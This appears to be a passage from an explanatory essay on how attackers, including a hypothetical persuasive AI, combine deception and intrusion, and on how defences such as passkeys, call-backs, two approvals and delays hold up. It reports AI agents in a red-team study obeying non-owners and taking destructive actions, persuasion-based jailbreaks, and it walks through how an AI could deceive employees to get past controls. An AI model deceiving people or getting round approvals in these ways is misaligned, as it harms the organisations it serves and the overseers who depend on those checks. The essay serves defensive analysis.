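- In September, a second engineer interviewed for a job that didn't exist, including a video meeting with the supposed chief executive. The engineer then downloaded a collection of code that contained malware.
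- On 20 October, the attackers used a compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems.
- On 29 October, they moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets in four minutes.

The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea rejected the accusation. Binance froze about $2.85 billion of the money and promised to repay customers.

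The sham interview gave the engineer a normal reason to run a stranger's code, since programmers often have to complete a technical exercise when they apply for a job. It also gave them a reason not to mention it at work, because few people tell their employer that they are looking for another job. The attackers therefore didn't need a nondisclosure agreement like the one the fraudsters in the alleged $129 million scheme used to keep employees quiet.

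But the interview alone couldn't have emptied the wallets. The attackers had no hope of convincing the engineer to send away billions of dollars, and the engineer may not have had the power to do it. They needed deception to get a foothold and technical skill to turn it into control of the wallets. The headline *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) mentions the interview, but it could just as fairly have mentioned the hijacked AI tool.

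Companies give internal AI tools access to their systems to help with work. An attacker who controls an employee's computer may be able to hijack such a tool and use its access without persuading a colleague to share it. In 1995, Winkler and Dealy's testers had to phone dozens of employees to collect pieces of information that one such tool might now provide.

Binance said that it had stopped 57 other threats linked to North Korea in 2026. If each had been a separate attempt on the same scale, the attackers would have succeeded about once in 58 tries. Most of the threats were probably smaller. Even so, a success worth billions of dollars can pay for many failures and months of preparation, as long as the attackers risk little if they are exposed, as when they work for a government that won't extradite them.

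Mandiant's investigations show another way of combining the routes, in which one group gets in, sometimes by phone, and hands the access to a second group that does the damage. The company has seen the handover take less than 30 seconds. Each group can specialise but depends on the other's silence, whereas a single AI that was good at both jobs wouldn't need a partner.

### What an intrusion can't do

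For some goals, there is no choice of routes, because no computer can provide what the attacker wants.

Physical work is the clearest case. An AI that controls every computer in a warehouse still can't lift a box, unless the warehouse has robots. But it can create a false order in the warehouse's system, and an employee will then pack the box. This is also social engineering, because the employee helps under a false belief. They read the false order in a record they have every reason to trust, and the attacker never has to speak to them. Here intrusion makes deception easier, which is the reverse of what happened at Binance.

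A false order works only for jobs that the organisation already does. It can get a package sent to the wrong address, but it can't easily get a laboratory to carry out a dangerous experiment it has never done, because the scientists would ask their director about it. An attacker who had read the director's emails could write a convincing reply from the director's account, but couldn't stop the scientists from bringing it up with the director in person.

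A lawful signature is another example. A hacker can paste a signature into a document or steal a company's electronic signing key, but the supposed signer can say that they never signed. If the attacker deceives the person into signing, they will confirm the signature to anyone who phones to check. The signer may be able to cancel the agreement after discovering the lie, but by then the money or goods may be gone.

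Payments fall between these cases. Software can transfer cryptocurrency without anyone's approval, and the transfer is hard to reverse, so control of the right computer was enough to move funds at Binance. A large bank payment often needs an employee to authorise it and may pass through other departments, one of which stopped a transfer in the alleged $129 million fraud.

Other goals, such as copying a database, deleting backups or shutting down a factory's computers, need no human help once the attacker has access. Some very large harms might also need only access, such as switching off power across a region, although the operators would work to restore it. An AI with such a goal would deceive people mostly to get in, and it could hack in instead if that were easy.

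Easy hacking helps much less with a plan that involves making or moving something dangerous. An AI could steal the instructions and the money for materials, but in most of today's laboratories a person would still have to do the work by hand. The AI would have to hire, deceive or threaten that person.

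## What stops deception from working

A company can protect itself from deception by teaching employees to recognise it, or by arranging their work so that a deceived employee can't do much damage. For example, a help-desk worker can learn the signs of a suspicious caller. The help desk's software can also block a password reset until the account holder's manager confirms the request, which protects the company even if the worker believes the caller.

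### Phishing training

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses an unusually careful trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. The hospital system randomly divided the employees into five groups of about 3,950 and sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page with either written tips or an interactive exercise. In the fifth group, they saw only an ordinary error message.

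The trained groups clicked on phishing emails 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. The content of the email mattered far more. A message about their Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8 percent of recipients, compared with 30.8 percent for one about vacation policy. Employees who had recently taken the mandatory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before. About 10 percent of employees clicked in the first month, and by the eighth month 56 percent had clicked at least once.

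The effect was small partly because most people ignored the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of them. Employees who completed an interactive exercise were about 19 percent less likely to click on a later email than those who left one unfinished. They may have been more careful people to begin with, although employees who completed the written version showed no advantage.

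The trial measured only the benefit of extra training, since even the untrained group took the annual course and knew that the hospital system ran phishing exercises. It also counted only clicks, so it can't show whether training made people more likely to report an email. But other large trials have also been discouraging. Ho and colleagues describe one with 14,000 employees in which training seemed to make people slightly more likely to fall for phishing. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) cites another, with 12,511 employees, that found no significant effect.

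UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) estimates that roughly 15,000 malicious emails could get through even if the filter were 99.9 percent effective. If recipients clicked on one in ten of these, training that lowered the click rate by 1.7 percentage points would prevent about 255 of the 1,500 clicks each month. That may be worth the cost of the training, but about 1,245 clicks would remain, and an attacker may need only one.

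### Recognising AI voices and text

People are also poor at recognising AI-written text. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 participants couldn't tell AI-written news from human-written news, even when it came from a small model that anyone can download. After about 30 items their accuracy fell, and they increasingly called everything fake. People who write with AI every day do much better, according to research cited in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). But recognising AI text is little help against fraud, because honest colleagues also use AI to write their emails.

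An artificial voice is more suspicious if it is presented as the chief executive's. In an experiment described in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), listeners thought a cloned voice and a real recording came from the same person about 80 percent of the time, and they correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated about 60 percent of the time. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, also found that 172 young adults did better than chance with cloned voices, but their confidence did not predict whether they were right. An employee who feels certain that the boss is on the phone may therefore be no more reliable than one who has doubts.

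*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) reported a worse result for recorded scam calls. Its 22 listeners were right only 37.5 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. But all the human recordings came from two people reading a script with hesitations written into it, and they may have sounded unnatural. Brief training doesn't seem to help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) played 30 people about 12 minutes of labelled examples, but this barely improved their ability to tell the voices apart. The listeners' brain activity did begin to differ between human and AI speech, so longer training might work better.

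Knowing the speaker may help people detect a cloned voice. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that a clone might be less convincing to a partner or close friend. But *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites a study in which people who knew a professor recognised a clone of the professor's voice only 37 percent of the time. Most employees probably know their chief executive's voice about as well as those listeners knew the professor's.

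Participants in these experiments were listening for fakes, which people answering the phone at work usually aren't. Telling employees to be more suspicious would cause many false alarms. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), people asked to sort emails accepted 25.3 percent of the phishing messages and rejected 11.2 percent of the legitimate ones. If one email in a thousand is phishing, someone with these error rates would reject about 112 legitimate emails per thousand and still accept the phishing email a quarter of the time.

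People detect deception better when they can examine something other than the message. The student who recognised Claude Mythos 5's malware could read the code, but help-desk workers need their employer to give them a way to check a caller's story.

### Logins tied to the genuine website

Passkeys and physical security keys protect people who can't tell a fake website from a real one. When an employee registers with a website, their phone, computer or security key creates two matching cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and gives the other to the website. At each login, the website sends a new random number, and the browser adds the address of the site it is actually connected to. The device signs both with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the matching key.

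The device uses each secret key only for the website where the employee registered it. If a phishing email leads to a perfect copy of the login page at a slightly different address, the device has no key for that address and the login fails. The employee also has no password or code to read out to a caller. Codes sent by text message are weaker because an employee can type one into the fake page and the attacker can immediately enter it on the real one.

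Attackers can get around security keys through account recovery. Employees lose their phones, so somebody must be able to register a new device for them. If a help desk does this for any caller with a plausible story, the attacker doesn't need to defeat the key. Clorox alleges that its contractor handled passwords and login codes this way. A company could instead require employees to collect a new key in person, or have a manager who knows them confirm the request. Security keys also stop protecting an account once the employee has logged in. Malware on the computer can use the open session, and a caller can persuade the employee to give a malicious program access through the genuine website.

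### Calling back

To check an unexpected request, an employee can hang up, look up the supposed caller's number in the company directory and phone them. This defeats cloned voices, faked caller ID and forged emails, because the employee reaches the real person.

Calling the supposed sender to verify a request fails if the employee uses a number from the suspicious message, because an accomplice may answer. It can also fail if the attacker has changed the directory or redirected the real person's calls, for instance through a SIM swap.

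A more common problem is probably that the employee never calls back to check. An impostor can claim that the deal will collapse in ten minutes, or that checking would break a confidentiality agreement. Brinsa argues that employees who hold a payment while they check should be able to count on the company's support, even if the caller really was the boss. Without that support, junior staff who follow a call-back rule risk offending someone who could dismiss them.

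### Two approvals

Payment software can require two people to approve a large transfer from separate accounts, so deceiving one of them isn't enough. How much this helps depends on whether the second person checks the request independently. Suppose a fraudster can deceive each approver 20 percent of the time. If the approvers check independently, the fraudster deceives both 4 percent of the time. If the second approver only asks the first, who believes the story, the second might agree 90 percent of the time, and the fraud would succeed 18 percent of the time.

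Brinsa recommends that someone who wasn't on the call confirm the receiving account, using information that the callers didn't supply. Fraudsters could still deceive both approvers separately, or invite them to the same fake video meeting, where each would see that the other believed the callers.

In the alleged $129 million fraud, an employee at the New York investment bank had already authorised a $2.85 million transfer when the operations department stopped it at the last moment, Edelson reports. Prosecutors say the same method succeeded at the Rhode Island bank a month later.

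According to Brinsa, the indictment mentions the New York bank's back office in half a sentence and doesn't explain why the office acted. It may have followed a rule, noticed an unusual account or been lucky. The published accounts also don't show whether the Rhode Island bank had a similar check that failed. The case therefore proves only that a company can still save its money after an employee has been completely deceived, if someone else can stop the payment.

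### Delays and limits

A bank or company can hold large payments to new recipients for a day and notify several people. The delay gives the employee time to have doubts and the real chief executive time to see the notice. It works particularly well against false urgency, because no argument can make the software release the money sooner. But a delay achieves little if nobody reads the notices. Fraudsters can also split a payment into amounts too small to trigger the delay, or keep reassuring the employee until it ends. Victims of romance scams often believe the scammer for months, so one more day may not help them.

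Limiting what each employee can do reduces the harm from any successful deception. The tax employees who helped Kevin Mitnick could look up a stranger's records because their jobs gave them access. Software could have alerted a supervisor after an unusual search, or shown each employee only the records for cases assigned to them. With access restricted that way, Mitnick would have had to find the right employee and invent a reason that matched an open case.

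An attacker can get around such limits by collecting a little information from each of many employees, as Winkler and Dealy's testers did, or by deceiving an administrator who can change the limits. Companies also weaken these limits when they give an AI tool broader access than any of the employees who use it.

### Letting AI screen messages and approve requests

If people are easy to deceive, a company might let an AI read messages first, or even approve payments. An AI doesn't get tired or fear the boss, and it can compare every request with years of records.

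How well an AI model catches phishing depends heavily on its instructions. Litvak tested 11 models with ten sets of instructions on 2,000 invented emails, half of them phishing. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, missed under 1 percent of the phishing emails when told to put security first, but 97 percent when told to put efficiency first. A company that wanted a quick, helpful assistant could therefore remove most of its protection against phishing without realising it.

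Models detected phishing best when instructed to check whether the sender's address and the link belonged to the same domain. They caught up to 93.7 percent of the phishing emails and wrongly blocked 3.8 percent of the legitimate ones. If most of the 15 million emails a month that pass UC San Diego Health's filter are legitimate, this error rate would mean blocking about 570,000 legitimate emails a month, or roughly 25 per employee.

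Attackers could also adapt. When the sender and the link shared a domain that the attacker had registered, the same approach caught, in the worst case, only half as much phishing. The models had correctly followed their instructions to treat matching domains as a sign of honesty, but an attacker can easily arrange a match. Litvak suggests giving models outside information, such as when a domain was registered. Newer models would probably do better overall, but they would still need evidence that the attacker can't fake.

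### Talking AI agents into harmful actions

An AI that can act on messages is itself a target for social engineering. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six agents with email accounts, long-term memory and control of their own virtual computers. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks in February, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

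Some agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information or took destructive actions. In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to keep an invented password secret, then pressed it to delete the email containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, but after repeated requests it reset its whole email set-up and lost access to its mail. The researcher needed only persistence, not a false identity. Persistence had also been enough to get past many mobile carriers' staff in the SIM-swap study.

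The researchers weren't trying to measure how often agents fail, and the agents resisted some attempts, including one at social engineering. Shapira and colleagues also acknowledge that the makers of OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, advise against letting untrusted people message an agent directly, which the set-up allowed. But an agent that handles a company's email or approves requests from customers has to deal with strangers, so following that advice would rule out much of the work that companies want agents to do.

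Persuasion techniques meant for people can also work on models. *Persuade AIs* (Shi, 2025) describes experiments that reworded forbidden requests using 50 strategies from social science, such as emotional appeals. The success rate was close to 90 percent, although Claude models were very resistant. In longer conversations, the researchers convinced a model that the earth was flat. More capable models were sometimes easier to persuade, perhaps because they understood the arguments better. These models are now several generations old, and getting a chatbot to write forbidden text is different from getting an agent to approve a payment.

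If an AI approves requests, the attacker has to deceive the AI instead of an employee, and in one way that is easier. An attacker may get only one or two chances to deceive a bank employee. But if the bank uses a model that anyone can download, the attacker can practise on an identical copy thousands of times without anyone noticing. Whatever works may also work at other companies that use the model with similar instructions. However, the company can correct every copy of its AI overnight, whereas eight months of training barely changed how its employees behaved.

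A safer arrangement lets the AI block a request but never approve one alone. An attacker who deceives the AI must still get past the people and procedures that were already in place. The AI could still block legitimate payments by mistake, and employees might become careless because they assume it has checked everything. Simple rules can be enforced by an ordinary program instead, such as one that refuses to pay unregistered accounts. An attacker can't talk their way past this rule, but they can deceive the person who registers accounts.

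### Against a far more persuasive system

If an AI could convince anyone who talked to it for an hour, detection would be almost useless, because the employee would end up believing the lie. The other defences would weaken to different degrees.

| Defence | What the AI could still try | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Login tied to the website | Ask the employee to log in and do the task, or persuade whoever registers new devices | Seconds per login, but perhaps a day without access after losing a device |
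| Call-back | Persuade the employee not to call | A few minutes, or hours if the other person is travelling |
| Two approvals | Persuade both people, or have one convince the other | A second person's time, and a wait when that person is away |
| Delay | Keep the employee convinced until it ends | Slower payments and some missed deadlines |
| Limits on each employee | Persuade more employees, or whoever sets the limits | More requests to colleagues for access |

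Defences hold up best when software enforces them. An employee can skip a call-back that exists only in a handbook. If the payment system won't release money until the real chief executive has confirmed it with a security key, deceiving the employee is not enough. The AI would then have to deceive the chief executive, or an administrator who can change the system. Changes to the system's rules therefore need at least as much protection as payments, including a delay and a second approval.

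It also helps if the AI can't find out whom to persuade. Software could choose the second approver at random from 20 qualified employees and tell nobody until the request arrived. If the AI had already won over three of the 20, there would be a 15 percent chance that the software chose one of them. To be sure of success, the AI would have to win over all 20, and any failed attempt could expose it.

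Some of these measures cost little money. At an annual interest rate of 5 percent, holding a $2.85 million payment for a day costs about $390. Counting only interest, the delay would pay for itself if it prevented one theft of that size in every 7,300 such payments. Inconvenience is a bigger obstacle. A company may lose a purchase because its payment arrived late, and managers who have to approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them.

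Limits on access are harder to enforce in an emergency. A hospital can't make a doctor wait until tomorrow for a patient's records, so it needs a way to override the normal limits. An attacker could exploit the override by claiming that a patient is dying. The hospital can restrict each override to one patient's records, notify several people immediately and review every use. These precautions wouldn't prevent the first deception, but they would make it hard to steal a million records by repeating it.

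None of these procedures would help if the AI persuaded the person who is entitled to decide. A call-back to the chief executive can confirm that an order is genuine but not that there are good reasons for it. For the most dangerous decisions, an organisation can require agreement from people who work for different employers and get their information from different sources. A laboratory might need approval from an outside safety committee before starting a hazardous experiment, and the committee could insist on evidence that its own members had checked. Honest researchers might have to wait weeks for an answer, and if the AI were useful enough to them, they would have a reason to ask for a faster procedure.
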